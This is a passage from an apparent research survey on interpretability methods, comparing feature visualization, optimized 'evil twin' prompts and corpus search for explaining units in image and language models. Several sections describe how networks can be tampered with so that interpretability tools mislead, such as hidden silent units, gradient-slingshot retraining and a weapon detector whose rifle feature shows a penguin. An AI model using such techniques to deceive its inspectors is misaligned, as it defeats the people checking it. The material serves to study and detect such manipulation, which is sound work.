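$$\bar{y} = y + \Delta y, \qquad \Delta y = \max\big(0,\ (\alpha\Theta + \beta\Theta^{\perp})\cdot x + b\big).$$

Here $x$ is the input from the previous layer, $\Theta$ holds the weights of the original unit, and $\Theta^{\perp}$ is a set of weights the researchers chose to be perpendicular to $\Theta$. The constant $b$ is so negative that no photograph brings the sum above zero. This means $\bar{y}$ equals $y$ on photographs.

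The trick works because visualizations activate units much more strongly than photographs do. Suppose the added unit's weighted sum never exceeds 10 on a photograph and its bias is $b = -12$, so the unit stays silent on photographs. The search begins by raising $y$, which also raises the added unit's weighted sum because its weights point partly along $\Theta$. Once the sum passes 12, the unit starts to fire. Its gradient points mostly along $\Theta^{\perp}$, so the search now produces the pattern the researchers chose.

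All 512 units in the layer ended up with nearly identical visualizations. The network's accuracy did not change, and its predictions were the same as before on all 15,878 images from two other collections, one of which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Starting the search from a photograph instead of noise did not help.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes images optimized for a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain area that responds to faces, an optimized image raised the predicted response about four times as much as a portrait photograph did. The researchers caution that the model may not be processing the optimized image as a face in any everyday sense.

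The gap between synthesized images and photographs is smaller in networks that have undergone adversarial training, which makes them resistant to small deliberate changes in their input. In one such network, some photographs activated a unit slightly more than its visualization did. Geirhos and colleagues had to lower the silent units' threshold so that these units fired on a few photographs, and accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%.

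### The path-similarity check

Both constructions require modifying the network. Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether photographs and visualizations take different routes through the original Inception-V1, by comparing their activations layer by layer. They used visualizations of last-layer units because each stands for a known class. If a visualization for "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats, such as units for paws.

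For each layer and each pair of images, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of activations. This is 1 if both images put the layer's activations in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They averaged it over pairs of photographs from the same class ($s_{\text{same}}$), pairs from different classes ($s_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs of a visualization and a photograph of its class ($s_{\text{vis}}$). The similarity score for a layer is

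$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

The score is 1 when a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 when it resembles them no more than an airplane photograph does. If the three averages were 0.22 for visualizations, 0.20 for different classes and 0.40 for the same class, the score would be 0.1.

Comparing every pair would have taken about 1,800 years, so the study used ten random classes, ten visualizations for each, and a sample of the pairs. It covered 138 layers and sub-layers and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

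The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern. The rise is weak evidence of shared processing, because the search had maximized the network's output for that class, and different computations can produce the same output.

A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail only because they are off-distribution, so Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with photographs from the two other collections. Same-class photographs within each collection still resembled each other much more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. However, this control compares unusual photographs with one another, while the visualizations were compared with ordinary ImageNet photographs. It therefore does not show how closely an unusual photograph, or a drawing, would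 resemble ordinary ImageNet photographs.

The check is also sensitive to layout. In the largest layer, the correlation covers 802,816 values, one for each of 64 channels at each of 112 × 112 positions, so two images with the same features in different places can have a low correlation. The baseline allows for layout differences between photographs of the same class, but visualizations often repeat one pattern over the whole image, which may account for some of their low score. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much.

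Görgün and colleagues found a similar separation in a late layer. On a two-dimensional map of activations for five dog breeds, standard visualizations all fell at one point, away from the photographs. VITAL's images, which are built to match photographs' activations, fell among photographs of the right breed.

A visualization that passes the check can still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would activate the usual units in every layer, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

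### What a maximum reveals about a unit

Better visualization methods might avoid these problems, but Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method based only on a unit's maximum and minimum can be guaranteed to work for most kinds of unit.

In this setup, a unit is a function $f$ that maps images, with every pixel between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. The viewer knows an image with the highest activation, an image with the lowest, and both activations, and may use any rule to predict the activations of other images. The error is the largest mistake over all possible images.

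A viewer who always guesses the midpoint between the two activations has an error of at most half the range, $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. By the theorem, for any rule and any unit $f$, there is another unit $f'$ of the same kind, with the same two images and activations, on which the rule's error is at least half the range. So no rule can guarantee a smaller error than guessing the midpoint. This applies to neural networks in general, including those trained to minimize average error on some data.

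The proof uses pairs of functions that agree at the extremes and disagree in between. For an image with a single pixel $x$, suppose one unit's activation stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then rises steadily to 1, while another's rises steadily to 1 by $x = 0.5$ and stays there. Both have activation 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.5$ the first has activation 0 and the second has activation 1. Any single prediction for the image $x = 0.5$ is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A large enough network can compute either function exactly.

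Even knowing that a unit is linear isn't enough when there are several pixels. Consider two units that read two pixels:

$$f_1 = 0.99\,x_1 + 0.01\,(1 - x_2), \qquad f_2 = 0.01\,x_1 + 0.99\,(1 - x_2).$$

Both units have their lowest activation, 0, at $(0, 1)$ and their highest, 1, at $(1, 0)$. On the image $(1, 1)$, the first gives 0.99 and the second 0.01. The earlier result that the best input for a linear unit is parallel to its weights does not apply here, because it assumed an image of fixed length. When each pixel has its own limits instead, the best image depends only on whether each weight is positive or negative. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularizing the search can make a linear unit recoverable again.

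| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can the viewer predict activations? | Can the viewer tell whether an activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is part of a neural network | No | No |
| Its activation only rises, or only falls, as pixels get brighter | No | No |
| It is convex (its graph never bends downwards) | No | No |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is small |
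| It is linear in several pixels | No | No |
| It is linear in one pixel, or constant | Yes | Yes |

The theorem guarantees that a misleading unit $f'$ exists, but not that training often produces one, and Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. People predict activations from visualizations better than chance, which is consistent with the theorem. The error also covers every possible image, most of which are noise, although a viewer may care only about photographs. The result is not a reason to prefer corpus search, because the argument also applies to the few dataset images that activate a unit most.

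The theorem matters less for finding rare mechanisms. To show that a unit's activation can exceed a given level, a researcher only has to run the network on one input that makes it do so, without predicting any other activation. In the theorem, the viewer also gets the true maximum, whereas gradient ascent may stop at a lower one, so a failed search doesn't show that no input activates the unit above that level.

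### Changing the photographs instead

Someone can also tamper with a network so that the photographs that most activate a channel are misleading but its synthesized image is not. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) continued training the image classifier AlexNet to push towards zero the activations of the ten photographs that most activated each channel in a layer, while keeping the network's outputs the same. Afterwards, different photographs, mostly of different subjects, activated the channels most, but the channels' synthesized images hardly changed. The network's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

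They also pushed photographs of goldfish to the top of every channel's ranking. For one channel, most of the top photographs then showed goldfish, but the synthesized image still suggested cats. The overall ranking of photographs changed less than the top of the list. Its average correlation with the original ranking was 0.53 after the first attack and 0.65 after the goldfish attack, where 1 means no change.

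Nanfack and colleagues warn that this does not mean synthesized images are more robust, since they had not tried to change them. In a later attack, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, 2024) changed the top photographs and the synthesized images at the same time. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, 2024) retrained a network without adding units, mainly in the off-distribution region between noise and a chosen picture, so that gradient ascent would end at that picture. The top photographs stayed largely the same, so comparing them with the visualization can reveal this attack.

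### Keeping the search close to a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a way to make synthesized images pass through the network more like photographs. The search starts from a photograph $x_0$ and maximizes

$$f_v(\tau(x)) - \lambda\,\big\| f_\ell(\tau(x)) - f_\ell(\tau(x_0)) \big\|,$$

where $f_v$ is the activation of the chosen feature, $f_\ell$ gives the activations of an early layer, and $\tau$ is a random crop with added noise, applied to both images. The penalty keeps the early activations close to those of the original photograph. A penalty on the pixels themselves allowed only faint changes, and a penalty in a late layer let distorted patterns appear.

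When the researchers repeated the path-similarity check on Inception-V1, averaging over layers, ordinary visualizations again did badly. The accentuated photographs correlated more strongly with photographs of their class than those photographs did with each other.

Synthesized images could beat the baseline just by exaggerating what a class has in common, so beating it doesn't make them more natural than photographs. Suppose each photograph's activations are the sum of a part shared by the whole class and an unrelated part of its own, and the shared part accounts for a quarter of the variance. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.25, while an image whose activations contain only the shared part has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them.

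The result shows that synthesized images need not fail the way ordinary visualizations do. But the similarity comes partly from the starting photograph and the penalty, which also limit what the search can find. Without the penalty, the images drifted back towards ordinary visualizations. The researchers acknowledge that revealing some features may require images that depart from the original, which the penalty discourages. The problem is worse for a mechanism that no photograph activates. Any image that activates it must produce different activations from photographs somewhere in the network, so a stronger penalty makes the mechanism harder to activate.

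### Silent units as unused mechanisms

A silent unit is an extreme case of a rarely used mechanism. None of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs activates it, so a search of those photographs would return the ones that activate the original unit and would not reveal the silent one. Gradient ascent found the added units throughout the layer. The visualization misrepresents how the unit responds to photographs, but it correctly shows that something else can activate the unit. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network rather than to confirm an explanation, and using them together with dataset images.

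The experiment is still limited evidence that synthesis finds unused mechanisms in general, because the researchers built the silent units so that the search could find them. The silent units' weights include a share of $\Theta$, which links the original unit's response to the hidden one and leads the search from one to the other. A silent unit without this link might stay below its threshold throughout the search and contribute no gradient.

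It is also unclear how many silent units ordinary networks contain. The path-similarity check compares whole layers, so a low score could come from units that photographs never activate or from ordinary units firing in unusual combinations. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by listing the units that fire on a visualization but on no photograph in a large collection. In the altered ResNet-50, that list would include the silent units.

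*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) gives a milder example from an unaltered network. The researchers synthesized inputs for SAE features of a diffusion model. These features can be more or less active at different stages of removing noise, and one feature's strongest visualization came from a stage at which it was active less often on the dataset. How often data activates a feature can therefore be a poor guide to how strongly a search can activate it.

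Synthesis can also miss a mechanism that ordinary data uses all the time. In the fooling circuit, the feather route has no gradient at any point in the search, so restarting from different noise would never reveal that unit A responds to feathers. An attacker could exploit this by planting a decoy. Bareeva and colleagues altered a weapon detector that misclassified assault rifles as harmless, and the visualization of its rifle feature then showed a penguin.

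Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a search could avoid the problem for silent units by raising the activation only to a chosen level. A researcher could run the search twice, once with the limit set near the highest activation on any photograph and once with no limit. On the altered ResNet-50, the limited search should show the original pattern, and the unlimited search should show the hidden one.

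## Do optimized prompts run the same mechanisms as ordinary text?

Photographs and feature visualizations took mostly different paths through Inception-V1 until the last third of the network. Language models allow a sharper comparison because researchers can build a nonsense prompt that produces nearly the same answers as an ordinary one, then compare how the model computes its answers to each.

### Evil twins

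Such nonsense prompts got their name from *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023). One twin of "Describe the star formation process." was "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". To find a twin, the researchers gave the original prompt $p^*$ to the chat model Vicuna-7B, collected 100 of its answers $d_1, \dots, d_n$, and ran GCG to find a prompt $p$ that makes those answers as probable as possible. They measured closeness by the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers, which they estimated as

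$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ln P(d_i \mid p^*) - \ln P(d_i \mid p)\big].$$

Only the second term depends on $p$, so raising the probability of the answers also lowers the divergence.

The star-formation twin scored 4.4 nats, so the original's answers are typically about 80 times less probable after the twin than after the original. That factor is for the whole answer, and over 100 tokens, for example, it comes to about 4% per token. The researchers showed the 100 answers to GPT-4 and asked for a prompt that could have produced them. GPT-4 suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which scored 16.3 nats, a factor of about 12 million. Across 100 prompts, GCG's twin was closer to the original than GPT-4's suggestion 92% of the time when GCG started from that suggestion, and 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens.

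GPT-4 wasn't given the original prompts, so this doesn't show that nonsense works better than a careful paraphrase. Some of the sensible words in a twin may also be left over from GPT-4's suggestion. But the twins often worked on models that weren't used in the search. With GPT-4 as the judge, 75 of 100 twins found on Vicuna got the top mark on Google's Gemini Pro, and 36 got it on Claude 3 Haiku.

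### Early evidence of separate pathways

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) examines the internals of two small language models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, as they complete factual statements. It compares human templates, such as "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", with soft prompts and with five-token templates from AutoPrompt, a predecessor of GCG. OPT-1.3b answered correctly 46% of the time with AutoPrompt's templates and 29% of the time with human ones.

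The model's output was also more concentrated after AutoPrompt's templates, with an average entropy of 3.9 against 4.7. Attention, which sets how much each token draws on earlier ones, fell on slightly fewer tokens, but on OPT-1.3b the difference was tiny compared with the variation between templates. The clearest difference was in which neurons were active. On a scale from 0 to 100, their overlap was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same type and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different types.

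Kervadec and colleagues then picked out the neurons most typical of each prompt type and listed the words that activate them. In OPT-350m, the neurons typical of AutoPrompt responded largely to programming terms such as "handler" and "iterator". The researchers suggested that only natural prompts use a genuinely linguistic circuit. Their evidence includes only four AutoPrompt neurons in each model, and in OPT-1.3b those neurons responded to many more ordinary words. The prompts also led to different answers, which may explain some of the internal differences.

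In a more informative control, they ran AutoPrompt on three untrained copies of OPT-1.3b, and the resulting prompts had 0% accuracy in nearly all cases. Optimized prompts therefore depend on something the model learned in training, though perhaps for another purpose.

### Probes that separate the two, and what happened when researchers removed the difference

Evil twins largely avoid the problem of different answers, because they are optimized to elicit roughly the same answers as natural prompts. In the 2025 study that found many rare tokens in optimized prompts, Melamed and colleagues compared natural prompts with their twins in 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters. At each layer, they took the activation vector of the prompt's last token and ranked its entries by how much their average differed between the two kinds of prompt. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier,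 on only the top few entries, and it distinguished twins from natural prompts with high accuracy.

Probes did no better than chance at separating natural prompts from other natural prompts, as expected, and little better than chance at separating natural prompts from randomly generated ones. The second result is surprising if the random prompts were strings of random tokens, which should be at least as easy to distinguish from natural prompts as optimized twins are.

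A probe can detect a difference that the model never uses, so Melamed and colleagues zeroed the entries that separated twins from natural prompts and measured how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. They expected a larger change for twins. Zeroing these entries changed the predictions more than zeroing random ones, but in most layers the effect was about the same for twins and natural prompts. The exceptions were mainly the first and last layers of some models.

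Ordinary prompts also need the separating entries, so these entries are not used only for nonsense. The equal damage from zeroing them is weaker evidence that they do the same job in both cases, because ranking by the raw difference in averages favours entries with large values. Zeroing a large entry may disrupt the model whatever the prompt.

Melamed and colleagues also converted the last token's activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. In chat-trained models, the predictions for a twin and its original were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few. The final convergence was inevitable because GCG had selected the twins for matching outputs. The middle layers, where the predictions differed, are better evidence of whether the two prompts run the same mechanisms.

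### Fillers, keywords and the last token

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, changed the prompts rather than the activations. Using a variant of GCG, they found 208 ten-token prompts that made the language model Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia. This match is stricter than a low KL divergence in that the words must be identical, but it covers only one continuation.

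Deleting tokens whose removal left the continuation unchanged shortened 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. GCG optimizes a fixed number of tokens, so some of them are probably padding. The last token could almost never be deleted, and it tended to fit the text that followed. Most neighbouring pairs of tokens inside the optimized prompts never occur in the Pile, but the pair formed by the last token and the first word of the continuation was about as common as pairs in natural text.

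Next they tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Half had 15 or fewer, and these "key" tokens usually had substitutes with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Other tokens, the fillers, could be replaced with hundreds of unrelated tokens but could not be deleted.

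Some replacements changed the continuation in a sensible way. One prompt contained "Phoenix" among fragments of words, and the model's continuation mentioned the largest city in Arizona. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed this to the largest city in Canada. This is hard to explain unless the model was using its ordinary knowledge of cities. Such cases were a minority. About 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation, and in 59% of those the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old word.

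These tests gave similar results on natural prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in a natural prompt without changing the continuation, and the last token again mattered most. Shuffling the tokens ruined the continuation for both kinds of prompt. The researchers conclude that optimized prompts work through the same general properties of language models as ordinary text does.

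Melamed and colleagues, who introduced evil twins, had earlier reached a less reassuring result. Replacing single tokens with a marker for unknown words usually disrupted twins more than natural prompts. The two findings are compatible because a marker that almost never appears in text is a harsh replacement, while Rakotonirina and colleagues looked for any of 10,000 replacements that would work.

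*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports that models can learn from such text. The researchers replaced the instructions in a small training set with nonsense equivalents and trained three models on the result. In a standard comparison of chat answers, these models won 47% to 52% of the time against models trained on the original instructions. However, the answers in the training set were unchanged, so the models may have learned mostly from those.

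All these studies chose prompts for the output they produce. A prompt chosen to activate one inner unit is less constrained, because the computation after that unit doesn't have to produce a sensible result, and this allows more interference.

### How unrelated features add up

Superposition lets a network store more features than it has dimensions, but their directions overlap. Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores five features. The target feature has direction $(1, 0)$, and the other four, A, B, C and D, lie at 60°, −60°, 75° and −75° to it. A unit subtracts a threshold of 0.6 from the first coordinate and sets negative results to zero. A and B each add half their strength to the first coordinate, and C and D each add about a quarter of theirs.

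| Active features | First coordinate | Unit's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Target at strength 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| A alone at strength 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C alone at strength 1 | 0.26 | 0 |
| A, B, C and D at strength 0.5 each | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| A, B, C and D at strength 1 each | 1.52 | 0.92 |

No single unrelated feature activates the unit, but four of them together, each at half strength, activate it even when the target is absent. Their second coordinates cancel, so the layer's activation vector is exactly the one the target would produce at strength 0.76. If each of the four is independently active on one token in a hundred, all four are active together on one token in 100 million. The threshold therefore works well on ordinary text, but a search can still find inputs that activate the unit without the target.

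A search would use such combinations even when it could use the target itself. Suppose it can set every feature's strength freely, as long as the squared strengths add up to a fixed total. The unit's activation is highest when each strength is proportional to its feature's overlap with the unit's direction, just as the best image for a linear unit is parallel to its weights. Here 39% of the total would go to A, B, C and D. If a unit's direction overlapped by 0.05 with each of 10,000 other features, about 96% would go to them. The share is presumably lower for prompts, because each token activates several features at once, so real text can't set them freely.

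*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether gradient-based attacks exploit interference between features. The researchers trained small classifiers that had to represent their classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The attacks' changes to the input matched the best changes calculated from the classes' directions in that layer, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When the researchers forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change its inputs.

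In their image classifiers, interference predicted the pattern of an attack well when the layer was very narrow (a correlation of 0.89 with two dimensions and ten classes) but poorly when it had as many dimensions as classes (0.16). Yet accuracy under attack was between 11% and 14% at every width. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only cause.

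They also found that networks trained on strongly correlated inputs arrange their features in similar ways. Among these networks, 98% of attacks on one also worked on another, compared with 5% when the inputs were uncorrelated. An evil twin that transfers between models could therefore still rely on interference.

Interference might be visible as an unusually large number of active features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained SAEs on the image classifier ResNet18 and counted the active features. In the last stage, the average was 126 for clean images and 351 for images altered by a strong attack. In earlier layers the increase was only 10% to 40%. The SAEs were trained on ordinary activations, so some of the extra features may be active because the SAEs work poorly on unusual inputs.

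None of these experiments used text, so they did not test whether interference is common in prompts that GCG or EPO finds for an SAE feature. Nothing in the mechanism is specific to images, though.

### Three explanations for a high activation

When an optimized prompt strongly activates a unit, the intended mechanism may have run because the prompt contains a garbled form of what the unit normally detects. The prompt may instead have activated the unit through a different real mechanism, as in the fooling circuit, where the same unit had one route for feathers and another for donuts. Or the activation may come from interference. Researchers looking for rarely used mechanisms most want to find a different real mechanism, and most need to rule out interference.

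| Explanation | Remove the parts that activate the unit on ordinary text | Write a natural version of the prompt | Remove the unit's activation and watch the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended mechanism | Activation collapses | It works and resembles known examples | Output changes as it does on ordinary text |
| Different real mechanism | Activation survives, but collapses when a few other parts go | It works but is unlike known examples | Output changes in a way that fits the new examples |
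| Interference | Activation shrinks a little with each of many parts | Activation fades as the text becomes natural | Little change, or a change unrelated to the text |

The ablation in the first test can mislead if the researcher looks only at the unit's final activation. In the two-dimensional example with all four features at half strength, removing A lowers the first coordinate from 0.76 to 0.51, which is below the threshold, so the unit goes silent. This makes A look like the whole cause, although it supplied only a third of the value. Measuring the value before the threshold is safer. The researcher should also remove the same parts on natural prompts, since the ablations by Melamed and colleagues show that parts which distinguish optimized prompts can matter just as much to ordinary ones.

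If no ordinary text is known to activate the unit, the researcher has no intended parts to remove. The researcher can still optimize several prompts from different starting points and check whether they activate the unit through the same few parts. Agreement suggests a mechanism, but it could also arise because the features that overlap most with the unit's direction turn up every time.

To make the natural version, the researcher can delete the padding, keep the key tokens and write ordinary sentences around them. A search can also produce natural text. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) argue that optimized prompts are gibberish because the usual objective rewards only the probability of the answer $a$, not that of the question $q$. They instead draw questions from $P(q \mid a) \propto P(q)\,P(a \mid q)$, which is the tilted distribution with $\ln P(a \mid q)$ in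 place of the activation and $\beta = 1$. Their sampler starts from a fluent question, proposes replacing, inserting or deleting tokens, and accepts each proposal with a probability chosen so that the samples converge to this distribution.

On 371 question-answer pairs, with a model of about 1 billion parameters, the sampled questions were more fluent than those from any other method tested, and they made the answer only modestly less probable than the true questions did. Putting a unit's activation into the same formula would give a way to search for natural versions of an optimized prompt. Finding one is strong evidence against interference, since the text could occur in ordinary use. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because a mechanism that detects an exact password is real even though the password has no paraphrase.

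The downstream test is weakest at identifying what caused an activation. A neuron passes on the same signal whatever raised its activation, and in the two-dimensional example no later layer could distinguish the four unrelated features from the target. Interference can therefore change a model's behaviour as much as the target feature would. The test is more useful for SAE features, because researchers use SAEs to interpret activations, and the network may never use the direction an SAE finds. If removing that direction has no effect on an optimized prompt but does on ordinary text, the high activation was probably an artefact of the SAE.

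## When does searching a large corpus find what synthesis misses, and the reverse?

Corpus search is the standard way to find inputs that activate a unit in both image and language models. The inputs it finds are known to be natural, but the search can only return what the dataset contains.

### One scan for many units

De Schamphelaere and colleagues compared MAEM with a typical corpus search. They cut 10 million tokens of web text into 595,404 overlapping windows of 64 tokens, ran Qwen3.6-27B on each, and compared the activation at every token with each target direction. For each target, they kept the window with the best-matching token.

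Almost all the GPU time in a corpus scan goes to running the model, and one run serves every target. With 512 targets, the scan took about 54 minutes of GPU time, or 6.3 seconds per target. If extra targets add almost no time, a scan uses less GPU time than EPO at four targets, less than GCG at twelve, and less than an already trained MAEM at about 960.

Cardoso and colleagues consider corpus search a good way to survey thousands of SAE features, but think it takes too much computation for directions that come from other methods or for groups of units. Saving the activations for later targets takes 3.3 terabytes for one layer of Qwen3.6-27B over 320 million tokens, and each additional layer or model needs its own saved activations.

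### How the top passages mislead

The researcher also has to decide which activating inputs to read. Suppose a unit's activations on 10 million tokens follow a standard normal distribution. The sixteen highest lie roughly between 4.7 and 5.3, so they reveal little about what moves the unit from 1 to 4. If the researcher instead draws inputs at random from everything above a threshold, most will lie just above it, and few will show what activates the unit strongly.

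Zhou and colleagues measured this bias in a two-dimensional toy distribution by comparing a hard threshold with the tilted distribution that EnergyDPS aims for, at the same average activation. At an average of 7, 1.9% of the inputs that passed the threshold lay within 0.05 of it, compared with 0.8% of the tilted distribution's inputs above the same level. At an average of 5, the two shares were nearly equal (1.03% and 1.01%), so the bias was larger at the higher activation. One remedy is to divide the range from zero to the highest activation into bands and take some examples from each.

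The choice of corpus can change what a unit appears to represent. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the last layer of the language model BERT. Within one dataset, a neuron's top sentences seemed to share a clear concept, but in another dataset the same neuron seemed to encode a different one. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

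This happens partly because each dataset covers only a narrow range of English sentences. BERT also places sentences from different datasets in different regions of its activation space, far enough apart for a simple classifier to identify the dataset. The top sentences for a direction therefore come from the edge of a different region in each dataset, and can have little in common. Some directions did keep a consistent meaning across datasets.

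Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) reports such a check on neurons that promote a particular next word. The top prompts for each neuron came from at least two of the collections that make up the Pile. This check helps, but two collections can still share a bias.

Searching a corpus can confuse correlated features, and adding more text of the same kind does not fix this. Suppose 99% of the legal passages in a corpus are in German. There is about an 85% chance that the sixteen passages that most activate a unit for legal language are all German. If they are, a researcher cannot tell from them whether the unit responds to law in general or only to German law. Cardoso and colleagues argue that synthesis can separate the two because it builds an input that causes the activation. They also cite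 evidence that correlational methods can produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialized networks. However, a synthesis method that relies on a generator may bring the correlation back, since the generator learned it from similar data.

### Predicting a unit's response from photographs and synthesized images

If synthesized images isolate what a unit responds to, they should help people predict its behaviour. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on channels of the image classifier Inception-V1. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The reference images were either photographs from ImageNet or images synthesized with the 2017 method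 of Olah and colleagues.

In the first experiment, with 10 participants, people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthesized images (chance is 50%). They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. With a single strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthesized images. People also did better with photographs on channels that the researchers had picked for having easily interpretable synthesized images.

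The task somewhat favours reference photographs over synthesized images. Both the reference photographs and the two photographs to choose between came from the extremes of the channel's range, so a participant could often succeed by noticing a general resemblance, including a similar background that merely accompanies the relevant feature. A synthesized image that correctly left out the background would give the participant less to match.

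Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict how a change to an image would affect a channel's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated the channel and made two versions, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. They placed the square to reduce the activation as much as possible in one version and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the version that activated the channel more. The experiment had 323 online participants and two experts, and each online participant saw only one type of reference image.

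| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nine synthesized images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthesized images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. People did better than chance even without reference images, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object would matter. A mixture of five photographs and four synthesized images helped no more than either type alone. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier task online with some of the same channels, photographs again helped more than synthesized images, so the advantage of photographs depends on the task.

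Both studies used the 2017 method, and image synthesis has improved a good deal since then, so the 92% and 82% don't measure current methods. The newer studies described earlier tested whether people could describe VITAL's images or see a shared concept in EnergyDPS's, not whether they could predict how a unit responds to a new photograph.

### Matching an activation in a language model

Researchers working with language models have mostly compared the activations that each method reaches. MAEM's texts came closer to the target activations than the best corpus windows did, both in the fluency test and on a separate set of 486 activations. On the separate set, a single MAEM text per target had an average similarity of 0.76 to the target, against 0.57 for the best window in 10 million tokens, and it was closer than that window on 92% of targets.

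More data closes this gap slowly. Each doubling of the corpus between 1.25 million and 10 million tokens raised the similarity by about 0.025. The best of eight MAEM texts averaged 0.82 on the same targets. If the gain per doubling stayed constant, corpus search would need about ten more doublings, to about 10 billion tokens, to match the MAEM average. De Schamphelaere and colleagues do not extrapolate their trend, which may not hold that far.

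A better-matched corpus can help much more. The researchers tested 21 domains outside MAEM's English web text: nine web collections in other languages, eight programming languages and four sources of mathematics. For each, they compared the best of eight MAEM texts with a search of 10 million tokens from that domain (4 million for shell scripts). MAEM won in 12 domains and lost in seven (Hindi, Thai, Go, Haskell, SQL and the formal proof languages Lean and Isabelle). Greek and shell scripts were too close to call.

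MAEM beat the English corpus in all 21 cases. For Thai activations, the average similarity was 0.42 for the best English window, 0.74 for MAEM's best text and 0.79 for the best Thai window. Searching Thai instead of English text raised similarity about as much as fifteen doublings of the corpus would at the earlier rate. Some of the corpus's wins may come from duplicated text, since the text just before the target occurred word for word in the corpus for 38% of the Isabelle targets and 31% of the Lean targets. Such overlap was rare in Hindi and Thai, so it probably does not explain those results.

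### Concepts that a search overlooks

A direction can also represent a concept that no single activation expresses cleanly. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built steering vectors, directions that shift a model's output towards a concept when added to its activations. For each of 334 concepts, they subtracted the model's average activation on 48 texts without the concept from its average on 48 texts with it. A language model then read eight texts from each method and chose the concept from ten candidates.

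It chose correctly for 95.8% of concepts when given MAEM's texts, 61.4% when given the top corpus windows, and 99.4% when given eight held-out texts that expressed the concept. For vectors representing 119 behaviours, such as a wish to avoid shutdown, it chose correctly 83.7% of the time with MAEM and 51.3% with corpus search.

The corpus probably contained suitable passages for many of these concepts, since they include ordinary ones such as calls to action, but ranking windows by one token's similarity to the vector often failed to bring those passages to the top. For the concept of wishing to remove safety precautions to be more helpful, the top window was a passage of religious teaching about repentance. MAEM produced a text in which Nikola Tesla regretted restrictions that limit "the good that could be done". Synthesis can therefore be useful even when natural examples exist, because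 it does not depend on a token that happens to align with the vector.

### Higher peaks and narrower descriptions

For SAE features, whether corpus search or synthesis works better depends on whether the researcher wants a strong activation or an account of everything that activates the feature. In the earlier test on 512 features, the best of eight MAEM texts exceeded the highest activation in the 10-million-token corpus for about 31% of them. The share was 14% with one text and 46% with 64.

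De Schamphelaere and colleagues then gave a language model 16 examples of each feature and asked it to describe what activates the feature. The examples were either MAEM's 16 strongest texts or the 16 strongest corpus windows, each from a different document. A judge used the description to predict which of 40 held-out windows would activate the feature. Twenty of the windows did, drawn from four bands of activation, and 20 did not.

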